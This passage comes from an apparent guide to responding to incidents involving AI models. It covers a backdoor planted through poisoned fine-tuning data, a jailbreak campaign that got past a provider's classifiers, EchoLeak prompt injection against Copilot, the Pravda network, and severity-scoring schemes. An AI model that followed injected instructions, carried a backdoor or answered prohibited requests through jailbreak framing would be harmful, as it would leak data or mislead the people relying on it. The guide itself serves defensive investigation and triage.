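Stolen credentials also make detection harder. In one of the cybercrime cases, an attacker stole a customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software to the provider, and used it for about three weeks. The attacker's requests arrived under the customer's name and mixed with its normal traffic. The customer had suffered a conventional intrusion and the provider was dealing with misuse of its model, so each had only part of the evidence.

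Leads also come from outside a provider's monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside its detection tools and enforcement team. In the jailbreak case, a post on a public forum could show that strangers copied the prompt from each other, which the provider's logs alone might not reveal. A bug bounty can reveal a working technique before the provider sees it in an attack, and the analyst can then search for earlier uses of it.

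### What the provider can and cannot see

The provider of a hosted model handles every request to that model, so it can see more of a campaign than any one victim, which can notice at most the attacks on its own network. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic could connect intrusions against roughly 30 targets.

The provider can also search old conversations for a pattern it has only just learned to recognise. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the jailbreak case, the analyst could search for the unusual framing and might find more accounts whose prompts the classifier had missed. If the provider still has the text, this is easier than looking for a stealthy intruder on a poorly logged server.

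An analyst often cannot read every conversation in a campaign. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, so the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. A classifier can still check the text as it passes through, but an analyst cannot compare conversations later. The platform in the virus research case used a zero-retention service to hide content, and its users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans. Privacy rules can have a similar effect. If staff may read only the conversations a classifier has flagged, they cannot see the ones it missed. In both cases the provider may still have account details, request times and traffic volumes, which can link accounts but do not show what their users asked.

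A provider that protects only its newest models also leaves its older ones exposed. Anthropic found that a researcher planning avian influenza experiments had exchanged thousands of messages with its older, weaker models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. The weaker models gave only limited help, but the activity continued for weeks.

A developer cannot monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights have been published, and use it without sending the developer any requests. One actor in China, who was building software for planning attacks on air defences, ran a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic could see the Claude conversations but had no comparable view of the other model. An attacker might also practise on an open-weight model first, so that a hosted provider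 sees fewer of the failed attempts that would normally reveal a campaign.

Anthropic shared its findings with other providers in several of these cases, which helps when an attacker moves between hosted services but not when the attacker runs a model on a private computer. If the eleven accounts in the jailbreak case become inactive, the provider cannot tell from its own logs whether the people behind them have given up or moved to a model that nobody monitors.

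## Analysing what happened, how far it reached and why

The software company has a screenshot of bad advice, and the model provider has eleven linked accounts. Each team now has to verify whether the suspected attack is a real incident (RS.MA-02), estimate its scope and impact and keep refining the estimate (DE.AE-04), and establish the sequence of events and the root cause (RS.AN-03). Nelson and colleagues cover these tasks in separate entries.

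Most of the answers about the Saturday-night password theft came from a telephone call, a list of two servers and a keystroke logger. The six-week database intrusion would take far longer to analyse, but the unfamiliar directories would probably still be on the server when a second analyst looked. A model, however, may give a bad answer once and a good one the next time, so a second analyst may not see the bad answer.

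### Reproducing a bad answer

A language model's output is partly random, so suppose that a fault appears with probability $p$ on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that $n$ tries all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a team needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tries. The approximation on the right works well when $p$ is small.

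| How often the fault appears | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same calculation, if 300 tries produce no bad answer, the fault probably appears less than 1% of the time, but it may still exist.

A single retry is a poor test of whether a reported fault is real. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about Russian disinformation to four chatbots, using four instances of each chatbot in each of two cities. For three of the chatbots, instances disagreed about whether a false claim was true only 3–4% of the time. Instances of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed 17% of the time, and 13.5% of Gemini's answers supported the false claim. These figures imply that when one Gemini instance gave a bad answer, another gave an acceptable answer to the same question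 roughly 60% of the time. That estimate comes from only 14 bad answers, but it suggests that somebody could easily dismiss a real fault after one retry.

Lowering the temperature, which makes answers more consistent, is a bad way to look for a rare fault. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so a fault that normally appears 1% of the time may never appear.

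For a backdoor, the wording of the prompt matters much more than the number of tries. Suppose a support agent at the software company reads the screenshot and asks the assistant the same thing in her own words, leaving out the unusual phrase because it seems irrelevant. The probability of the bad advice is then close to zero, and she could repeat her question 3,000 times without seeing it. To reproduce the advice, staff have to paste in the customer's exact text and use the same model version, system prompt and settings, which they can do only if the company logged them.

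Suppose they do this and the assistant gives the security advice in 27 of 30 tries. They then ask the original model, from before the company fine-tuned it, and it never gives the advice in 30 tries. The original model could still give the advice up to about 10% of the time, but that would not explain a rate of 90%. Staff have reproduced the answer and a random mistake does not explain it, so the company can reasonably assume tampering and declare an incident, although it still has to rule out sincere but bad advice in the training data.

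Now that the fault appears reliably, the company can look for the words that cause it. Staff can delete one word at a time and try each shortened question three times, which takes 120 tries for a 40-word question. If deleting a word stops the bad advice in all three tries, the word probably matters, because a fault that appears 90% of the time would be absent from all three by chance only once in a thousand. Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor, so staff may have to delete several neighbouring words at once.

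The model provider has an easier start because it stored the answers to the eleven accounts, so an analyst can read what the model wrote without reproducing anything. If the analyst resends one of the prompts and gets a refusal, that doesn't change what the account holder received. CoSAI's suggested questions for this stage include whether anyone bypassed the guardrails and whether the content was harmful or included sensitive information an attacker could take away. The analyst needs judgement to answer these questions, but already knows which content to assess.

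### Following the planted documents forward

To estimate an incident's magnitude, Nelson and colleagues recommend checking other potential targets for signs of it. If a team skips this, the incident can continue elsewhere unnoticed. In the password theft, the other targets were servers that the administrator's account could reach. In the dataset case, they are all the places where the 250 documents, or models trained on them, have since gone.

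| Where the attack may have spread | How it could get there | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Other datasets | Staff reused the forum posts for another product | Search the text for the phrase |
| Other fine-tuned models | Engineers trained several sizes or versions on the same documents | Use training records to list them, then test each with the customer's question |
| Compressed or adapted copies | Engineers shrank the assistant for mobile phones or trained it further for one client | Test each copy separately |
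| Models trained on the assistant's answers | Some of those answers contained the bad advice | Search the answers and test the new model |
| Customers with their own copy | The company licensed or distributed the model's files | Check delivery records and send the customers a test |
| The next dataset | The company saves support conversations as training material | Search saved conversations before using them |

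Once staff know the phrase, most of these checks are quick. They should also search the stored conversations for it, because some customers may have followed the advice without complaining. Testing the adapted copies takes more care, because further training may have weakened the backdoor without removing it. If a copy gives the bad advice 5% of the time, staff need about 60 tries to detect it reliably, compared with one or two for the original.

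The same attacker may have planted other documents with a different trigger, which a search for the first phrase would miss. The company should therefore set aside everything from the accounts and forum names that supplied the 250 documents, even if it looks harmless.

Some documents may never have reached the model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) gives examples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council, gave the opening of a known article to Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B Base and checked whether the model could complete it. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But the lab could not get it to reproduce anything from a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even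 though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, were archived without their text, because the text loaded only when a browser ran a script.

Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages from the archive before training, which could explain the Doppelgänger result. A model can also learn from a text without memorising it, so its failure to reproduce a page does not prove that the developer excluded that page. If the software company kept the exact files it used for fine-tuning, it should search those rather than the raw forum posts to find out what the model was trained on.

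### What the jailbreak campaign obtained

The model provider should first sort the campaign's prompts by result. Suppose that of the 44 flagged prompts, the model refused 38 and answered six. An expert reads the six answers and finds that four contain only general information, while two include details the provider meant the model to withhold. Any prompts that match the campaign but that the classifier missed need the same review, since they are more likely to have succeeded than the flagged ones.

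The provider also needs to know whether the technique works on other subjects and models. The eleven accounts used it on one subject and perhaps one model, but other people could try it more widely. Staff can combine the framing with questions on five prohibited subjects and send each combination to three models. Sixty tries for each of the 15 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing the technique succeed at least once on any pair where it works 5% of the time. That makes 900 tries in total, and most of the work is in grading the answers.

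Staff should test both the model alone and the complete service. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and checked the exchanges with Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. The classifier blocked nearly every attempt with most of the jailbreaks, but 92% to 100% of attempts with the strongest one got past it. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may therefore fail against the complete service. The provider should still record it, because someone may later find a way around the classifier.

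### Whether the answers were accurate

An answer can be prohibited without being much use to an attacker. Researchers use the term "jailbreak tax" for a loss of accuracy like the one that disguised requests caused in Claude Opus 4. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an early sign of it from StrongREJECT (2024), a jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark's developers found that applying jailbreak techniques to ordinary exam questions lowered a model's scores. They used a language model to grade the harmful answers, but it may lack the subject knowledge to grade them accurately.

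Nikolić and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse school mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. If $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before anyone teaches it to refuse, and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, then

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

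A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. The tax excludes refusals, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low one. The tax varied widely across eight kinds of jailbreak. One technique reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while another that got past refusals about as well had almost no tax.

By 2026, the loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaks was much less of a protection. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured this loss on five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. Even after a jailbreak, it scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%.

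The two papers differ partly because of their methods. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which approximates a persistent attacker but not a careless one. Their questions were also multiple-choice, whereas an attacker may need a long procedure with every step correct. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning, and the average loss was 40% in a preliminary experiment with multi-step tasks. Zhu and colleagues still recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a capable model less useful. That conclusion is inconvenient for a company that sells such models, so there is little reason to suspect bias in its favour.

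The analyst in the jailbreak case should not assume that the two worrying answers are wrong just because the prompts were strange. The provider can measure how much this framing lowers the model's accuracy (the jailbreak tax) by applying it to a few hundred harmless questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did, which produces no more prohibited text. If accuracy hardly changes, the two answers are probably about as good as the model could have given without its safeguards.

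### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

The software company knows that its assistant has a fault and which phrase triggers it. A text search finds 250 documents that contain the phrase. They look like the cause, but a document can contain the phrase without having had much effect on the model. In other cases, there may be no distinctive phrase to search for.

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. The software company would need 100,000 training runs to do this for every document. Training-data attribution methods estimate the result without retraining.

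Many of them build on the basic adjustment in training, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$. Training on a document $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_z$, where $g_z$ is the list of gradients for that document, one for each weight. If $g_q$ is the same list for the bad answer $q$, the model's error on that answer changes by approximately $-\eta\, g_q \cdot g_z$. Adding up the effect over several saved copies of the weights gives a score:

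$$\text{influence}(z, q) \approx \sum_t \eta_t \, g_q^{(t)} \cdot g_z^{(t)}$$

A high score means that training on the document moved the weights in a direction that made the bad answer more likely. Influence functions, a related family of methods, also correct for how the rest of the training data would counteract that change.

Storing the gradients is a practical obstacle. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one document's gradients take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 100,000 documents would need 1.6 petabytes. Researchers therefore compress each document's gradients. Keeping 10,000 numbers per document reduces the total to about 2 gigabytes but makes the scores less exact. Computing the gradients takes roughly as much computation as another pass through the training data for each saved copy of the model used.

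*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied a method of this kind to an 8-billion-parameter model and more than 160 billion tokens of its original training data. Of the methods tested, it was the best at finding examples that influenced the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Text search can also cover more data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds exact matches between a model's answer and trillions of tokens of training text within seconds, but a match does not show that the passage caused the answer.

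The estimates can also be wrong. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) observe in *MAGIC* that, for large models, the predictions of existing methods often correlate only weakly with the actual effect of removing the data. Their own method is much more accurate, but it must work backwards through the training run, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

Even a perfect estimate of each document's effect could mislead the software company. If staff removed one of the 250 planted documents, the model would still learn the backdoor from the other 249, so removing any one of them has almost no effect. The company needs to estimate the effect of the whole group. If it uses attribution scores at all, it should use them to find candidates that the phrase search missed. It should then test the group by retraining the model without it.

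### Testing the suspected cause

Retraining without the suspect documents is the strongest test available, and a company that fine-tunes on 100,000 documents can often afford it. Staff would train one model without the 250 suspect documents and another without 250 randomly chosen clean ones, then ask each model the customer's question 300 times. If the second model still gives the bad advice and the first never does, the suspect documents almost certainly caused it. Training also involves chance, such as in the order of the documents, so repeating both runs would make the result more reliable.

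If the model still gives the bad advice after retraining, staff may have missed some of the documents, or the fault may come from somewhere else. The system prompt is worth checking before retraining, because someone could have edited it and comparing two versions takes minutes.

Comparing copies of the model from different dates can narrow the search with less work. Versions trained on different data are more useful for this than copies saved during a single training run, because training software usually shuffles the documents, which spreads the planted ones throughout the run. If the model the company trained before it opened the web form does not have the fault and the next version does, the web form becomes the main suspected source.

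Fully retraining a large model from scratch is usually impractical. A developer could instead train a small model with and without the suspect documents, or continue training an early copy of the large model on the remaining data with and without them. Both are weaker tests, because a small model may not learn the same behaviour and an early copy may already have learned from some of the suspect documents.

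None of these experiments shows anyone's intentions, so the company still needs its provenance records to tell planted advice from sincere advice. Similarly, the password team learned from the keystroke logger how the intruder got the password, but not who the intruder was.

In the jailbreak case, the provider already has the prompts, which are the immediate cause, but it still has to find out why its safeguards failed. Staff can send the prohibited request without the unusual framing, and the framing with a harmless request. If the service refuses the prohibited request on its own but answers it with the framing, the framing made the difference. Staff should also check what each safeguard did. If a classifier scored the exchange as harmless, it needs better training examples. If it flagged the exchange correctly but failed to stop the answer, there is an ordinary software fault to fix. Staff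 can't tell from these checks whether one person controlled the eleven accounts.

### The Pravda network

Researchers who studied the Pravda network saw similar chatbot answers but disagreed about how common they were and what caused them. The network is about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them, and the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suspected that they were meant to influence language models. Its researchers called this "LLM grooming". Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda.

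In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the audit *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces the full text, including the method. Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April and reported a much lower rate in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*.

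| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 questions, five adapted from NewsGuard |
| Answers per prompt from each chatbot | 1 | 8 |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the gap in the repetition rate. In one prompt, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which he had not done, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. Another third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a malicious user trying to generate misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around safeguards, so the audit partly measured resistance to jailbreaks. NewsGuard also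 counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing all of them.

The two studies' findings on links to Pravda sites are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the Harvard study, 34 of the 320 answers to the ten narrow questions (10.6%) linked to a Pravda site. No answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, did so. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

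The 5% figure is the better guide to how chatbots answer plain questions about these claims, though 13 questions are too few for a general rate. Alyukov and colleagues also ran their test about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, so companies had time to correct some answers. UTS (2025) describes a later retry of two of NewsGuard's prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's original results could still be right, because both the chatbots and the pages they could search may have changed.

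The problem persisted in 2026. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a study of a different Russian organisation by the British think tank Demos. Across five models, 16.6% of answers could serve the propaganda, 52% rejected or debunked it, and 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions. If those unwarned answers also count as failures, the total rises from 16.6% to 47.5%. OpenAI objected that its model in the test was available only to developers and had since been retired.

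Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If a user asks about an obscure claim that appears only on Pravda sites, a chatbot that searches the web will find those sites. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions, including broad ones.

That is good evidence against a general takeover of chatbot answers, but it does not rule out a deliberate attack. On a well-covered subject, thousands of reliable pages would outweigh the planted ones, so a campaign would succeed mainly where coverage is thin. Lawfare also describes these gaps, called data voids, as something disinformation can exploit. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk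 whether or not the Western press covers it. Publishing in bulk could still fill many voids without anyone choosing them. Under RS.AN-03, investigators are meant to identify both vulnerabilities and threat actors, which here could be the data voids and the network.

Neither study shows that Pravda articles changed a model's weights. A link in an answer is evidence that the chatbot found the page by searching, and NewsGuard switches between claims about search results and claims about training data. DFRLab later examined training more directly and found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl had grown from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. But the training data for the Llama model it tested ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material, so the lab could not test whether a model had learned from it. DFRLab predicts that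 these pages will skew future models, which is plausible for obscure subjects.

A company's response should depend on whether the false claims come from search results or from training data. If they come from search results, the company can block the sites, although NewsGuard points out that new ones keep appearing and that the same claims are available from their original sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources, so the claims can also arrive through respectable websites. Blocking a site will not remove claims that a model learned in training.

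A developer could separate these explanations by asking each question many times with web search on, with it off, and with only the Pravda sites blocked. If the false answers stop when search is off, the model probably did not learn them in training. If they stop when only the Pravda sites are blocked, those sites supplied them. If they continue without search, the developer should look for the claims in the training data, though the model may have learned them from RT or another original source instead of from Pravda.

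## Setting severity and priority

Both organisations have now declared an incident, and both have other work waiting. The engineers who could retrain the software company's assistant also maintain its accounting software, and the model provider's analyst has other campaigns to examine. Each organisation has to judge the incident's severity (how much harm it does or could do) and then set its priority (how soon to handle it, and with what resources). A severe incident whose outcome nobody can change may get a lower priority than a less severe one that a handler can stop in ten minutes.

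### The NIST scales

Cichonski and colleagues give a scale for each of the three factors they use to rank incidents: functional impact (the effect on services), information impact (the effect on information) and recoverability (the effort needed to recover).

| Scale | Categories |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | None: all users still get all services. Low: critical services continue, less efficiently. Medium: some users lose a critical service. High: all users lose at least one critical service. |
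| Information impact | None. Privacy breach: someone accessed or took sensitive personal data. Proprietary breach: the same for proprietary information. Integrity loss: someone changed or deleted sensitive or proprietary information. |
| Recoverability | Regular: predictable with existing resources. Supplemented: predictable with extra resources. Extended: unpredictable, and likely to need outside help. Not recoverable: for example, stolen data is already public. |

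An incident's priority depends on how easy it is to recover from, as well as how severe it is. Cichonski and colleagues consider an incident with high functional impact and an easy recovery the ideal candidate for immediate action. They suggest passing part of the work to a more senior team that can plan a longer response if an attacker has already published stolen data.

Nelson and colleagues give a wider list of factors but don't set fixed levels for them. Besides the effects on services and data and the difficulty of recovery, they advise handlers to consider how important the affected asset is, how far the attacker has got, and what kind of attacker it appears to be.

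### Three incidents on the same scales

| | Password theft | Dataset case | Jailbreak case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Low | None, or Low if staff switch the assistant off | None |
| Information impact | Privacy breach | Integrity loss | None |
| Recoverability | Regular | Supplemented | Regular for the service; not recoverable for the output |

The password theft is the easiest to score. Rebuilding two servers slows some staff down but does not stop a critical service. One server held payroll files, so the team should assume a privacy breach unless the logs show that the intruder never opened them.

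In the dataset case, the attacker only added documents, but the scale refers to information being changed or deleted. The information rating therefore depends on whether the model's weights count as information. The weights did change, and they belong to the company, so integrity loss is the better reading. A rater who didn't count the weights as information would choose None.

The company has to retrain the assistant or go back to an earlier model. It can predict how long that will take but needs several days of a machine learning engineer's time, which makes recovery Supplemented. If the retrained model still gave the bad advice, the rating would become Extended.

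In the jailbreak case, the hosted model works normally for every customer, and nobody has lost any data. Blocking accounts and improving the classifier are routine. However, the provider cannot take back the two answers that contained details it meant to withhold, or the framing if an account holder posts it on a forum.

Sorting these incidents by the two impact scales alone would put the jailbreak last, because the scales mostly measure harm to the organisation and the harm here falls on outsiders. That ranking would be sensible if the model had only written rude poems, but it would be a serious mistake if the answers helped someone build a weapon.

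This problem also arises outside AI. If criminals rent servers from a hosting company and use them to attack hospitals, the hosting company's services and data are also unaffected. Nelson and colleagues list damage to customers, business partners and others among the reasons for responding quickly. Cichonski and colleagues offer their categories only as examples, so an organisation can add a scale for harm to outsiders and still follow the guide.

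### What CVSS measures

Many security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, describes the purpose of CVSS as helping response teams calculate the severity of vulnerabilities quickly and easily. CVSS rates vulnerabilities rather than incidents, so its base score doesn't depend on whether or how often attackers have exploited a flaw.

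The base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability it causes. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formula is

$$\text{score} = 6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + E$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ are the three losses, each worth 0 for None, 0.22 for Low and 0.56 for High. $E$ measures ease of exploitation and reaches about 3.9 for the easiest attacks. The result is rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If all three losses are None, the score is 0 however easy the attack is.

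A rater who sees no such loss in the jailbreak case would score the weakness at 0. Another might count the jailbreak as a Low loss of integrity, which would give an easy attack by an ordinary account holder a score of 4.3, in the Medium band. Neither score would depend on the content of the answer, so the rude poem and the weapon would score the same.

CVSS fits the dataset case poorly for a different reason. It describes flaws in products that many organisations run, such as mail servers, whereas the planted documents affected one company's model. An analyst could score the web form's lack of checks, but the score would not measure how many customers had followed the bad advice.

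### EchoLeak

CVSS works better when an attack on a language model has conventional consequences. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), for example, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could follow those instructions and send internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything.

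CVSS was designed to measure loss of confidential data, but the two published scores, from Microsoft and NIST's National Vulnerability Database, still differ.

| | National Vulnerability Database | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Effects beyond the vulnerable component | No | Yes |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | None | Low |
| Score in version 3.1 | 7.5, High | 9.3, Critical |

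The raters agreed that the attack was easy and the loss of confidentiality high. Adopting only Microsoft's judgement about wider effects raises the database's score from 7.5 to 8.6. Adopting only its integrity rating raises the score to 8.2, and adopting both gives Microsoft's 9.3. Microsoft's judgement about wider effects seems better, because Copilot draws on data from several other services.

Converting scores into labels adds another source of disagreement. An analyst at Tripwire, a security vendor, matched Microsoft's severity labels to CVSS scores by finding an example of each label, and put Critical at 9.6 and above. Under that mapping, EchoLeak would be Important, although Microsoft called it Critical.

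### Severity schemes from Microsoft and OWASP

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a triage guide for machine learning as a supplement to Microsoft's "bug bar", the thresholds the company uses to rate reported flaws. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a fuller scheme, intended to give outside researchers and the company's engineers a common framework.

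Microsoft's severity scheme covers manipulation of individual answers, manipulation of the model itself (which includes data poisoning), and disclosure of information through the model's answers. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and treats the scheme as guidance for its staff rather than a formula.

These categories describe what happens to Microsoft's products and their data, not what a user can do to other people with a prohibited answer. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity should depend on consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions, not just the jailbreak technique. That is good advice when a model can open files or make payments, but in the jailbreak case any serious consequences would occur outside the provider's systems, where its analyst may never see them.

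The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026, and Spektion, a security vendor, listed it as the current version in mid-2026. AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with a score for the AI agent's own risks, a multiplier for the threat, and a factor for existing protections.

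An unofficial summary, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, lists an agent's autonomy and its range of tools among the features that increase severity. For example, the same hidden instruction can do more damage through an agent that pays invoices than through one that only writes text.

But neither invented case involves an agent, so AIVSS would mostly repeat a CVSS score that misses the important harm. Disagreements about that score, like the one over EchoLeak, would also affect the AIVSS result. There appears to be no published evidence that independent raters reach the same results with either AIVSS or Microsoft's scheme.

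### Scales for jailbreaks

Two newer scales ask what a jailbreak gives an attacker. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater adds up scores for four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
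- Breadth: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which raters can raise, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

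The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a similar framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign. The Forum warns users not to rely on version 1.0 yet, and Kumari reports that it plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

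Both scales compare a jailbreak with what attackers could do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. SecurityBrief UK notes that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

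A moving baseline works for deciding what to fix this week, but it is awkward for records because two identical jailbreaks a year apart could get different scores. Also, if an attacker can get the same answer from three other companies' models, each provider can rate its own jailbreak as adding nothing, and none of them has a reason to hurry. The Forum partly addresses this by saying that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless or that a provider should ignore it.

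Discoverability depends partly on the developers. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one scores the maximum. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A researcher with nowhere to report a technique privately may publish it, making it more dangerous.

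0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a third scale, from a bug bounty programme run by Mozilla, which gives most weight to how widely a technique works:

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3D)$$

$V$ is the share of tested companies whose models are vulnerable, and $M$ is the share of tested models that are vulnerable. $R$ measures how well the technique transfers to other subjects, and $D$ measures how dangerous the output is. All four run from 0 to 1. If the framing in the jailbreak case works on one company in five and two models in ten, with $R = 0.6$ and $D = 0.8$, it scores 5.0. If it worked on every company and model, it would score 8.2.

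That difference helps a bug bounty programme decide which companies to warn. It matters less to the model provider, because the two answers its model gave are no safer if competitors' models would have refused. The other two scales cover only cyberattacks, so neither applies if whoever ran the eleven accounts wanted help with chemistry. The provider could still use the questions about capability gain, breadth and ease.

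### CoSAI's preset values

CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data instead fixes its values in advance: priority 2, severity 75 and impact 60. It uses the CACAO format, an OASIS standard for machine-readable security playbooks. In CACAO, priority ranks a playbook against the organisation's other playbooks, with 1 as the highest. Severity rates the seriousness of the conditions the playbook addresses, on a scale up to 100.

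In CACAO, impact means how running the playbook affects the organisation, not how the attack affects it. A playbook that only investigates should therefore have a very low value. CoSAI's playbook only investigates, so its impact of 60 looks like a mistake or a rating of the poisoning itself.

The severity of 75 can only be a default, because it is the same for 250 bad documents in an abandoned test dataset as for a poisoned model that recommends drug doses in a hospital. A default helps when an alert needs a place in the queue and nobody has examined it yet. It becomes harmful if it stays on the record after an investigator has learned more about the incident.

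Elsewhere in its framework, CoSAI gives better advice, asking that each playbook contain severity criteria and that teams consider how far the incident has spread, its regulatory consequences and its effect on patients or customers. The software company could keep 75 as a starting value and require the first reviewer to replace it.

### Factors that separate minor from grave cases

Five factors together cover most of what these schemes leave out. The scale below is illustrative, not a published standard. The rater scores each factor from 0 to 3, using judgement for the intermediate values.

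| Factor | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm added | Nothing beyond what public sources already allow | Could kill people or stop essential services |
| Breadth | One exact prompt or question | Most subjects or tasks |
| Ease of repetition | Rarely happens again, even with expert effort | Happens almost every time, without skill |
| Dependent systems | One test copy | Hundreds of organisations with their own copies |
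| Irreversibility | Staff can undo the effects in a day | Nobody can undo the effects |

With $H$ for harm added and the other factors in order, the total is

$$P = H \times (B + E + D + R)$$

Because the score is multiplied by $H$, a broad, easy jailbreak that adds no harm scores 0, as it would under Anthropic's draft. The handler starts work immediately on a score of 18 or above, the same day on a score of 9 to 17, and the same week on a score of 1 to 8. A score of 0 gets the standard response.

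| | Dataset case | Jailbreak case |
|---|---|---|
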